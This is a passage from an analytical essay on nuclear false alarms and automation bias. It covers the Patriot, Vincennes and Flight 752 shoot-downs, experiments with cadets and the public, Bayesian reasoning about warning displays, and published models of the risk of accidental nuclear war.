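The senators' counts stop on 30 June 1980. In September 1985, Bowsher told Congress that false events were continuing and that NORAD was still working on the problem. He gave no number and described no cases, and he left the GAO's fuller assessment of the warning system for a closed session. No comparable public counts exist for later decades, so nobody outside the government can say whether the newer computers made such alarms rarer.

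Some of the gaps come from political caution as well as secrecy. In July 1980 Carter's domestic policy adviser, Stuart Eizenstat, proposed a White House study of the risk of accidental nuclear war. *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (1980), a memo, records that two other White House officials strongly opposed it. They argued that the Defense Department had already done a study and that a new one would invite political trouble for the president. It was reasonable to point to the existing study, but doing so left the question with the department whose equipment had failed.

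Even the American documents have come out slowly. Officials cleared Odom's Mount Hebo memo for release in 2013, 34 years after he wrote it. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) includes the memo among its papers, all of which came from Carter's presidential library. Detailed knowledge of how these calls worked therefore depends heavily on one administration's records and one military assistant's notes.

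Podvig found that the Soviet and Russian record is much thinner. Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that some Russians still denied that any false alarms had happened, despite first-hand accounts of the one in 1983. Alarms that junior officers dismissed within minutes, which make up nearly all of the American count, would be the least likely to appear in memoirs.

There is no public count of false alarms in the other nuclear states comparable to the American one. Some may have had few alarms of this kind, because a country without missile-warning sensors cannot receive false reports from them. China had no such system in 2015, according to Wright, who expected it to build one and to discover surprises and bugs, as the United States and the Soviet Union had.

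## Whether people usually overrule a mistaken machine: air-defence cases and experiments

People caught many of the nuclear false alarms on record, and none led to a launch. Air defence crews, who shoot down hostile aircraft and missiles, have been less fortunate. They also have very little time to judge threats from computer displays, and when they mistake a false threat for a real one, the result is usually wreckage, deaths and an official inquiry.

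Boards of inquiry investigate crews that fired, but there is seldom a report when a crew distrusts a wrong symbol and holds its fire. These cases can therefore show how people come to act on an error, but not how often they do. Experiments can measure how often, though their participants are under much less pressure.

### Two Patriot errors in Iraq

Patriot is an American system of radars, computers and interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Hawley, an Army psychologist who had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, led the Army's study of why its operators had mistakenly engaged the aircraft.

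The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, explains that the computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world and were so broad that the Tornado matched them when it began its descent. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

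The crew had evidence besides the symbol. The battery had used its identification friend or foe (IFF) system to send a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler version of the query that all coalition aircraft used.

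A missile would not have answered either, so the Tornado's failure to reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification. In November 1979, the lack of detections suggested a false alarm because NORAD's officers knew that their sensors were working. The Patriot crew had no way of knowing that the Tornado's equipment was faulty.

Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. They also could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had to reach headquarters by radio through a nearby battery. The American investigation concluded that they had fired in "perceived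 self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The second aircraft, an American F/A-18, was shot down because of a different kind of mistake. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready engaged the false track. The interceptor found no ballistic missile to hit and homed in on the F/A-18, killing its pilot.

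The officer either did not know about the automatic mode or had forgotten it. Like the SAC controllers who had bomber engines started in June 1980, he wanted a precaution he could reverse, but in this mode getting ready and firing were a single step. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he could have stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the board's reasoning was hindsight.

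Hawley wrote in a 2007 report that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a missile, which would make the case much like the Tornado's. The later account explains where the false track came from and is probably more accurate. Under that account, it is unclear whether anyone decided to fire, so the case is weaker evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence.

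### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The crews' trust in the computer came largely from the Army. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question", a phrase Hawley quotes. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training never covered this. The Army's own board criticized that training for its "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

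Hawley had a stake in this explanation because he had warned the Army in 1992 about overreliance on the automatic mode. But the British inquiry also blamed the training, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, largely agreed. The panel thought a largely automatic system with trusting operators would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries had to pick out nine enemy missiles among 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

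Two errors in eleven engagements is an alarming rate, but it measures only how many firings were wrong. Crews could have believed a much smaller proportion of false classifications. The panel estimated that about 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so crews and computers together must have handled nearly all of them correctly.

The design of the equipment is also partly to blame. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that when operators can comment on military software only at the final stage of testing, it is too late to change the basic design, and confusing controls and displays often survive. Whether or not Patriot's software was developed this way, the F/A-18 case shows the danger, because an order that sounded like a precaution was in effect an order to fire.

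### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, was mostly right this time. It recorded the airliner climbing steadily until the missiles hit it, but members of the crew reported that the plane was descending towards them.

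The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces the error to a brief IFF reading. One operator's display showed a code that the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14. The main computer never linked this code to the airliner, which was sending a different one. He had aimed his equipment at the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner automatically, so it may have picked up a military aircraft there.

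From then on, the sailor who kept the others informed about the aircraft was sure that it was an F-14. In roughly the last half-minute before the decision to fire, he reported, eventually yelling, that it was losing height. His own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. The captain's main adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but passed the reports on without checking. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew and considered reliable.

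The captain was fighting a group of small Iranian boats and had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes. The large screens he relied on could not show its changing altitude. When one officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if the computer had been his only source of information. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) go further in *What is Human in Judgment?*, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. They see it as a case of algorithm aversion, a preference for one's own judgement over a machine's advice, sometimes even when the machine is known to be more reliable.

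The official report does not support this version. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could identify types of aircraft, and that the sensors had given no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. The crew had no correct identification to reject, but they did have correct altitudes and speeds, which they misread or did not look at.

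The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked, and this one was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Both men were reviewing their own forces, and both cleared the captain. Crowe's argument is still fair, and it means that reading the screen correctly might not have saved the airliner.

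The USS Sides, a nearby frigate, also tracked the aircraft. Its captain judged it no threat, partly because of how far from his ship it would pass and because the ship detected no fighter radar from it. Two of his crew took it for a civilian flight. Their decision was easier than the one facing the Vincennes crew, since the aircraft was not coming towards them. But they had no better equipment, and their judgement makes it harder to argue that anyone would have made the same mistake.

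Direct sensor data helped operators at NORAD and SAC recognise false alarms, though people don't always use such data when they have it. The crew of the Vincennes also had good data available, but those who most needed it were listening to each other instead.

### Flight 752 and the misaligned radar

On 8 January 2020, a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected a counterattack.

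The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) was written by a team that could use classified intelligence but had no access to the operator or Iranian military records. Canada had lost 55 citizens and wanted to hold Iran to account, so the team was hardly neutral, but it separated what it could confirm from what it could not. Much of the detail still comes from Iran, whose final report Ukraine called a "cynical attempt" to conceal the truth, according to the BBC's *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752*.

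According to an Iranian commander, the air-defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times that night and had told all units to be vigilant. The operator's unit had arrived at its position around midnight, and its direction indicator was off by 105 degrees. The Canadian team found this consistent with the equipment's specifications. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, to the southeast of the unit, but would have seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

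The operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56. By Iran's account, he tried to report it to a coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the message did not get through. He fired 20 seconds after that, without the approval his instructions required, and fired again half a minute later. The Canadian team could not confirm the attempted call, but it knew of nothing that contradicted the claim that he had fired without permission.

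Nine airliners had left the same airport earlier that night without being shot down. The misalignment is therefore only part of the explanation, and the team concluded that it should not have led to a launch by itself. The warnings of cruise missiles probably mattered at least as much, because they gave the operator reason to expect what his misaligned radar then seemed to show.

The requirement to get approval should have brought a second person into the decision, but when nobody answered, the operator took the silence as a reason to decide alone. The duty officer at the Pentagon had also lacked a second check in October 1979, when no other radar confirmed the missile off Oregon, but he had held back.

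Iran's final report mainly blamed the operator's errors. The Canadian team also blamed the senior officials who had placed missile units on high alert near an international airport and left the airspace open. Their share of the responsibility is hard to dispute, because if they had closed the airspace, the operator would have had no airliner to hit.

### How nuclear warning differed

The F/A-18 does not appear in this comparison because nobody there clearly chose to fire.

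| Case | Time | Other evidence | Feared cost of waiting | Training or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | IFF query, with no answer | A missile hits the battery | Engage early and trust the system |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under four minutes for the captain | Correct altitude on the consoles | An aircraft attacks the ship | Defend the ship without waiting for an attack |
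| Flight 752, 2020 | 43 seconds from detection to launch | Call to a coordination centre, which failed | A cruise missile gets through | Obtain approval before firing |
| NORAD and SAC, 1979 and 1980 | About 5 minutes for a submarine attack, 17 for a land-based one | Working satellites and radars | Bombers and leaders lose time | Alert forces and confer |
| Petrov, 1983 | Decided in under 5 minutes, with about 30 before impact | Visual check from the same satellite | Leaders lose time | Follow the computer, as he remembered it |

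The nuclear officers usually had more time, but the difference was not enormous. A submarine attack would have left the president about as long to decide as the captain of the Vincennes had. The bigger difference was in what a person could do after believing the machine. The Patriot crew, the captain and the Iranian operator each judged the threat and controlled the weapon, so a single misjudgement was enough to kill people. If an officer at NORAD had believed a false warning, other people would still have had to make mistakes before anyone launched a missile.

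Waiting was also more dangerous for air-defence crews themselves. A Patriot crew that waited for more evidence while a real anti-radiation missile approached might have died within a minute. If NORAD's staff had waited during a real attack, the president would have had less time to respond. That mattered a great deal, but it did not put the same pressure on the staff to act at once.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research which found that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. If this holds for nuclear warning, an officer should be slower to believe a report of 2,020 missiles than a Patriot crew is to believe a report of one.

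The air-defence cases are most worrying for what they suggest about false alarms in a crisis. The Vincennes was already in a gunfight, and the Iranian operator was expecting cruise missiles. In both cases, expecting an attack made a harmless aircraft look hostile. The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 came in tense years but not during fighting, and several officers doubted them partly because a surprise attack seemed unlikely. The nearest nuclear equivalent to the air-defence cases is the Moorestown alarm during the Cuban missile crisis, which nobody seems to have recognized as false in time.

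### Experiments with cadets and the public

An experiment can count the people who resist a mistaken machine as well as those who follow it. In the most relevant recent one, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet tried to identify a target in an imaginary military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Giving up a correct answer because the algorithm disagreed would suggest automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer despite the algorithm's good advice would suggest algorithm aversion.

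The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task. The cadets were less prone to these distortions and matched their trust more closely to the algorithm's reliability. This is encouraging, because the researchers had thought it just as possible that officers would trust machines too much. People who expect to fight at high speed might easily come to depend on a system that is supposed to be accurate.

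The study acknowledges that it cannot show that military training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and 293 of the 529 cadets invited did not complete the survey. The public sample came from nine countries, so nationality may explain part of the gap. The cadets had probably also had far more experience with AI, because Horowitz and Kahn had written up the public's results by mid-2023 and the cadets took the test two years later.

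Cadets are also not yet officers. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought it showed what training could achieve. The survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and earned a tiny amount of course credit, could not reproduce the fear of an incoming missile.

The public results came from a much larger study, in which Horowitz and Kahn, who had registered their predictions in advance, gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm's advice, while people with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most. In their abstract, Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people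 who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

The description of the adviser is particularly relevant to the real cases. The Army had told Patriot crews that their system was reliable. Petrov and many other Soviet operators distrusted theirs, and American officers saw odd readings so often that they were used to doubting them.

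A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The warning systems' faults may therefore have helped their operators catch the false alarms. An officer who had seen no error in ten years might have been slower to doubt the display in November 1979.

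### Accepting a false alarm and missing a real attack

An officer has to recognise a real attack as well as reject false alarms. Someone who dismissed every warning would have been right in 1979, 1980 and 1983, but would also have dismissed the warning of a real attack.

Psychologists who study automation distinguish between errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both in a simulated flight task with students. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. These students did worse at monitoring than those without the computer, because they missed events it failed to flag. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations even when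 other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted them.

Officers at NORAD faced the same kind of conflict on 9 November 1979, but they believed the sensors. They had several advantages over the students: they worked in teams at separate posts, checking the sensors was part of their job, and they knew that an all-out attack was extremely unlikely on any given morning. The experiment is good evidence that people can have the correct data in view and still follow a mistaken machine, as the Vincennes case also suggests.

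People could also miss a real attack by refusing to believe a correct warning. There is little evidence about this error in the nuclear record, because no attack has ever come. Officers did take real launches seriously, such as the Soviet training missiles of March 1980, so they were not simply ignoring their screens. But it is easier to accept that a test is under way than that a nuclear war has begun, and nobody knows how long an officer would have spent looking for a fault in a true report.

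Air-defence crews have failed to respond to real attacks and have fired on aircraft that posed no threat, and correcting the first error can encourage the second. In 1987 Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on an American frigate, the USS Stark. The Navy then gave its captains clearer authority to act first, stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. A year later, the captain of the Vincennes had the Stark in mind when he fired at an airliner.

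After Patriot units had shot down two friendly aircraft, the Air Force took away their authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request to be practical. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. The Joint Chiefs' confirmation rule of June 1980 also made a mistaken response less likely but a real one slower, though to a lesser degree.

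### What expertise and accountability change

Experience alone does not seem to protect people. The adviser on the Vincennes who failed to check his console had served on the ship for five years, and the captain considered him his best air-defence officer. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, finds that how a system presents information can bias even highly trained users such as pilots.

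Knowing how a particular machine fails is probably more useful, as it seems to have been for Petrov. After 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot trainees to question the system's classifications, using incidents like those in Iraq. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. People can learn to recognize a past failure fairly quickly but may still miss one that looks different. Crews also moved on from these jobs before they had become truly proficient.

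The effect of accountability is harder to judge. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This might make a duty officer more likely to reject a doubtful warning, as it may have done with Petrov.

Military organizations can discourage officers from overruling a machine by protecting people who act within the rules. American investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedure. Crist censured the air-threat adviser on the Vincennes for failing to check his information, but Crowe objected and the defense secretary had the censure withdrawn. Petrov, who was right, received a reprimand over his logbook. An officer who knew of these outcomes could reasonably conclude that following a mistaken machine was safer for him than departing from his instructions, though the people involved may not have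 been thinking about their careers when they had to decide.

### From crews and students to duty officers

The air-defence cases probably make nuclear duty officers look more likely to act on a false warning than they were. Patriot crews were often inexperienced, the battery in Kuwait was poorly connected to other units, and the Vincennes crew was under attack. A duty officer at NORAD or SAC worked in a permanent command post with several independent sensors and open lines to the other command posts. Petrov was in a position more like the Patriot crew's, with one satellite and no useful second source, but he did not control a weapon and his life did not depend on reacting within a minute.

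Unlike duty officers, students and survey respondents lack training, colleagues and any real reason to care about the result, which could make them quicker to accept a machine's answer. They are also calm and rested, and nobody is shouting at them, which could have the opposite effect. Their machines make mistakes within a session of an hour or less, whereas a serious false alarm might come once in an officer's career, in the middle of a dull night shift. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the Patriot errors described the problem as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic", conditions that short experiments can barely reproduce.

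In the "Nuclear Biscuit", a virtual-reality study by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, participants play a president who has just learned of an attack. The study mainly tests how people respond to a warning that others have already passed on as credible. Duty officers in 1979 and 1980 worked at an earlier stage, deciding whether the warning should reach a president at all. The participants' closest real counterpart is Yeltsin in 1995, who had to rely on what his advisers told him.

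## What can be inferred from an alarm, and from a record without a launch

An officer who sees a mass attack on a screen has to weigh how often real attacks happen against how often the equipment shows one by mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. In odds form it reads:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

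The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if an attack is under way, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is no attack. Evidence that is 100 times as likely during an attack as without one multiplies the odds of an attack by 100.

### One display, in peacetime and in a crisis

Displays at American command posts falsely showed a mass attack in November 1979 and again on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980 (Wright, 2016, *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*). Over the eighteen months covered by the senators' counts, that is roughly 2.7 such displays a year. The long-run rate was probably lower, because those months include a cluster.

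Nobody knows the chance of a real attack, so suppose, for illustration, that it was 1% a year and that a real attack would always appear on the display. The odds of an attack on any given day would then be about 1 to 36,500. The display has a 1-in-137 chance of appearing when there is no attack, so the likelihood ratio is 137. Multiplying the daily odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 270 that a display means a real attack.

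If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1% a day, the odds before the display are 1 to 99, and the display raises them to about 1.4 to 1. The same display is now 58% likely to show a real attack, although the computer's reliability has not changed. This shows why it is worth asking, as William Perry, a former defense secretary, does in a passage Wright quotes, what might have happened if these glitches had come during the Cuban missile crisis.

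The officer can also check the direct sensor data. Suppose the satellites and radars would show nothing in only 1 of 1,000 real attacks, but would always show nothing when the fault is in a computer. If they show nothing, the odds of a real attack fall by a factor of 1,000.

| Situation (illustrative figures) | Odds of a real attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, display alone | 1 to 270 | 0.4% |
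| Ordinary day, sensors silent | 1 to 270,000 | 0.0004% |
| Crisis day, display alone | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| Crisis day, sensors silent | 1 to 720 | 0.14% |

On these figures, the officers of 1979 and 1980 could have rejected the display with some confidence even in a crisis. But much depends on the assumption that the sensors would miss only 1 real attack in 1,000. An attacker might begin by blinding them, and if they detected nothing in 1 real attack in 10, the probability that an attack was under way in a crisis would be about 12%, which few presidents would feel safe ignoring.

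American procedure in a crisis seems to have worked differently. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD reached a high-confidence assessment. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (the general estimate of how likely an attack was at the time). Positive indications from any two were enough, so a crisis combined with a false alarm from a single sensor could have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way.

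Strategic intelligence belongs in the calculation as the odds of an attack before the alarm. But tension makes both true and false alarms more believable, so strategic intelligence can't replace a second sensor, which helps to tell them apart. Blair also found that, in a crisis, NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. That makes some sense against an enemy who would strike the sensors first, but it also means that a broken satellite could have counted in favour of a false display, when a working one would have counted against it.

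Officers could also count the same evidence twice. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how one side might raise its readiness while checking a false alarm, and the other side might detect this and respond. The response would seem to confirm the alarm, but it should be treated as much weaker evidence of an attack than an unprovoked alert, because the first side's own precautions could have caused it. During an alarm, officers might find it hard to tell which side had moved first.

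### Petrov's five missiles

The same rule can be used to test Petrov's argument that five missiles were too few for a real attack. Suppose that Oko produced one serious false alarm a year and that the chance of an American attack was again 1% a year. When the siren sounded, the odds of a real attack would be about 1 to 100. Suppose also that 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The small number of missiles would then divide the odds by 50, making them about 1 to 5,000.

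On these figures, Petrov's reasons justified much more confidence that the alarm was false than the even odds he remembered, unless he thought in September 1983 that the chance of an attack was far higher than 1% a year.

The fact that there were only five missiles also mattered less than the popular story suggests. Even if 1 in 5 real attacks would start small, for example with a strike on the leadership, the odds that the warning was real would still be only about 1 to 250, because attacks are so rare. The argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles was a good one on a quiet night, but it would be dangerous to teach as a rule. In a crisis with a 1% daily chance of attack, the same warning would be about 7% likely to be real if small attacks were very unusual, and about 60% likely if 1 in 5 attacks started small.

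### The price of a stricter threshold

An officer who demands more evidence will believe fewer false warnings but miss more real attacks. Suppose that satellites and radars each detect 95% of real attacks in time, and that each gives two ten-minute false alarms a year. If an officer believes either one alone, he misses 1 real attack in 400 and believes four false alarms a year. If he waits for both, he misses nearly 1 real attack in 10, but their false alarms overlap only about once in 6,600 years. This assumes that the errors are independent, which was not true of the computer faults.

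Requiring two kinds of sensor looks clearly better on those numbers, but it leaves a leader less time to decide. Barrett and colleagues use "launch on warning" for a policy that needs evidence from one kind of sensor and "launch under attack" for one that needs both. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to their paper gives the decision time under each policy. The most likely values, in minutes, come from an earlier model by Michael Wallace and two colleagues.

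| Warning | One kind of sensor | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based attack on the United States | 20 | 15 |
| Submarine attack on the United States | 3 | 0 |
| Land-based attack on Russia | 16 | 11 |
| Submarine attack on Russia | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for the second sensor takes about five minutes in a land-based missile attack, which would probably still leave leaders enough time to respond. In a submarine attack on the United States, a president who insisted on confirmation from both sensors would in effect have decided to absorb the first warheads before responding.

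Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require two kinds of sensor in calm periods and accept one in a crisis. Bayes' rule partly supports this, because when an attack is more likely to begin with, it takes less evidence to reach the same level of belief. But in the example above, a crisis and one display together gave only a 58% probability of attack, which is far too low to justify firing nuclear missiles.

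How sure a leader should be of an attack before firing depends on how bad each mistake would be. If firing at a country that has not attacked is ten times worse than failing to fire before a real attack lands, then firing makes sense only when the probability of an attack is above 10/11, or about 91%. If it is 1,000 times worse, the threshold is 99.9%. The threshold rises further if submarines and bombers would survive to retaliate, because waiting would then do less harm. By the same reasoning, the threshold for a reversible step such as starting bomber engines can be very low.

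### What three successes prove

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people rejected the false alarm every time. Suppose these were three independent trials, each with the same chance, *u*, that people would fail to reject the alarm. The chance that they would reject all three is (1 − *u*)³, which equals 5% when *u* is about 63%. So, at the usual 95% confidence level, the record is compatible with a system in which people fail to catch nearly two in three false alarms.

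The true failure rate was very probably much lower than this upper limit, but three cases can't show that by themselves. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take 59 successes in a row, and ruling out one above 1% would take 299.

The alarms were not independent trials either. The displays of May and June 1980 came from the same fault, which the officers had already seen by 6 June. Even on 3 June, their organization had already spent months investigating the November 1979 alert. Petrov's case is the closest to an independent trial, since he worked in another country with different equipment.

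The alarms also differed in severity. The display of 28 May lasted six seconds and hardly tested anyone. Petrov faced a harder problem than the Americans because he had no independent sensor to consult in time. None of the alarms came during an acute crisis, so even many more like them would reveal little about how officers would behave in one.

The 63% also limits only the chance relating to the rejection of an alarm, not the chance of war, since a launch would have required further mistakes by more senior people. To estimate a limit for war itself, Barrett and colleagues count years instead of alarms. They take 1975 as the year when the modern warning and launch procedures were in place, and calculate that 37 years without an accidental war rule out an annual probability above about 8%. They concede that many readers will find this too high to be a useful test of a model. Extending the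 count to 2026 lowers the limit only to about 6%.

### Observation selection

A peaceful record might be even weaker evidence of safety if people could never have observed the alternative. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this argument about catastrophes that could end humanity. In its example, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of every 100 possible histories, 50 contain no catastrophe, 5 contain one that people survive, and 45 end with nobody left to study them. The catastrophe happened in only 5 of the 55 histories with observers, or 1 in 11. Someone who took this as the true rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5.

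The factor grows as survival becomes less likely. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on history deserve no confidence when the event would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the factor of 5.5 but argues that it shouldn't be used to infer the true rate from the record. If people already knew that the true rate was 1 in 2, and that nothing had killed everyone, they should expect to find a rate of about 1 in 11 in the record. But people who don't know the true rate should also count their survival as evidence that such events are rare. This cancels the correction exactly, so people who find 1 in 11 shouldn't adjust it to 1 in 2.

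Thomas illustrates this with Jacob, who flips a coin many times to estimate how often it lands heads. Each time it does, his dog has a known chance of barking, but it never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further information about the coin. Heads represent supervolcano eruptions, and a bark represents an eruption that kills everyone.

The cases still differ in one way, because Jacob would have survived a bark. Thomas therefore imagines a Martian who watches Earth and would have lived to see its inhabitants die out. The Martian and a human on Earth have the same information about past eruptions, so it is hard to see why they should reach different conclusions. Thomas acknowledges that one step is disputable, namely that ordinary reasoning about chances can ignore how many observers each outcome would leave.

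Thomas has the stronger argument, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. But a record of only three alarms leaves the true rate uncertain, just as a few coin flips would, so it is quite possible that people survived by luck.

The dispute has less bearing on nuclear war. Ćirković and colleagues list global nuclear war as a threat to humanity's survival, but they deal mainly with natural disasters. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) classes nuclear war as a global catastrophe but not an existential risk. If people had, say, a 90% chance of surviving to study such a war, the factor of 5.5 in the example would shrink to about 1.06.

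If a duty officer had believed a false alarm and a superior had caught the error, people would have survived to record it, and historians could in principle find out, as they did with the Soviet alarm of January 1978, when a false warning of a Chinese attack reached the General Staff. The shortage of similar American cases is therefore evidence that the first judgements were usually right, though secrecy and embarrassment weaken it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suspects that many incidents remain unknown because people wanted to avoid blame, and an officer who had believed in a false attack would have had good reason to keep quiet.

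Ordinary selection bias causes more trouble. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because he chose people who had survived. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all lived to 100, that would be good evidence. Petrov's alarm and the American ones are a little like the centenarians, since people remember them as rescues. The senators' count of every conference call in eighteen months is more like the random group, so it deserves more weight.

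### Models of accidental war

Several researchers have tried to calculate the risk of accidental nuclear war by modelling the steps that could lead to it. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data on false alarms to model the steps from an alarm to a launch. They concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning in a long crisis, there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. As Barrett and colleagues point out, the paper does not estimate how often such crises happen, so the figure is not an overall probability of war.

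In models of this kind, officers must explain an alarm before the time for a decision runs out. Barrett and colleagues assume that the chance of an alarm remaining unexplained falls exponentially with time. If officers need *y* minutes on average and have *w* minutes available, the chance that they run out of time is e^(−w/y). An American president would have about three minutes to respond to a submarine attack and 20 minutes to respond to a land-based one. If officers need 3.5 minutes on average, the value Barrett and colleagues consider most likely, the chance that they run out of time is about 40% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

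This explains why short flight times make these models so pessimistic. Their results also depend heavily on when an alarm counts as explained. On 3 June 1980, officers recognized the error within about three minutes, but NORAD gave its formal "no" only in the 29th minute. A modeller could reasonably use either time and get very different results. Barrett and colleagues say it would be useful to check the exponential assumption against data.

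Their own model covers both calm periods and crises. It multiplies the chances that a false alarm gets through each successive level of conference call.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | Most likely 2% a year, at most 6% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Missile Display Conferences | 43 to 255 a year | American data, 1977–83 |
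| Threat Assessment Conferences | 0 or 2 a year | American data, 1977–83 |
| Chance that a leader fires on a top-level false alarm, in calm | 1 in 3 on average | One case without a launch, the Norwegian rocket |
| The same chance in a crisis | 1 in 2 on average | No cases |

The estimated probability of accidental war averages 2% a year, with a median of 0.9%. The 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold spread. If leaders would never launch on a warning in calm periods, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

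The weakest inputs are the chances that a leader would fire. Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjust for the one known case, in which Yeltsin did not fire. This lowers the average from a half to a third. That is a standard way to express ignorance, but few people who have studied the alarms would guess that one leader in three would start a nuclear war on a false warning in peacetime. The 2% therefore depends heavily on a statistical convention.

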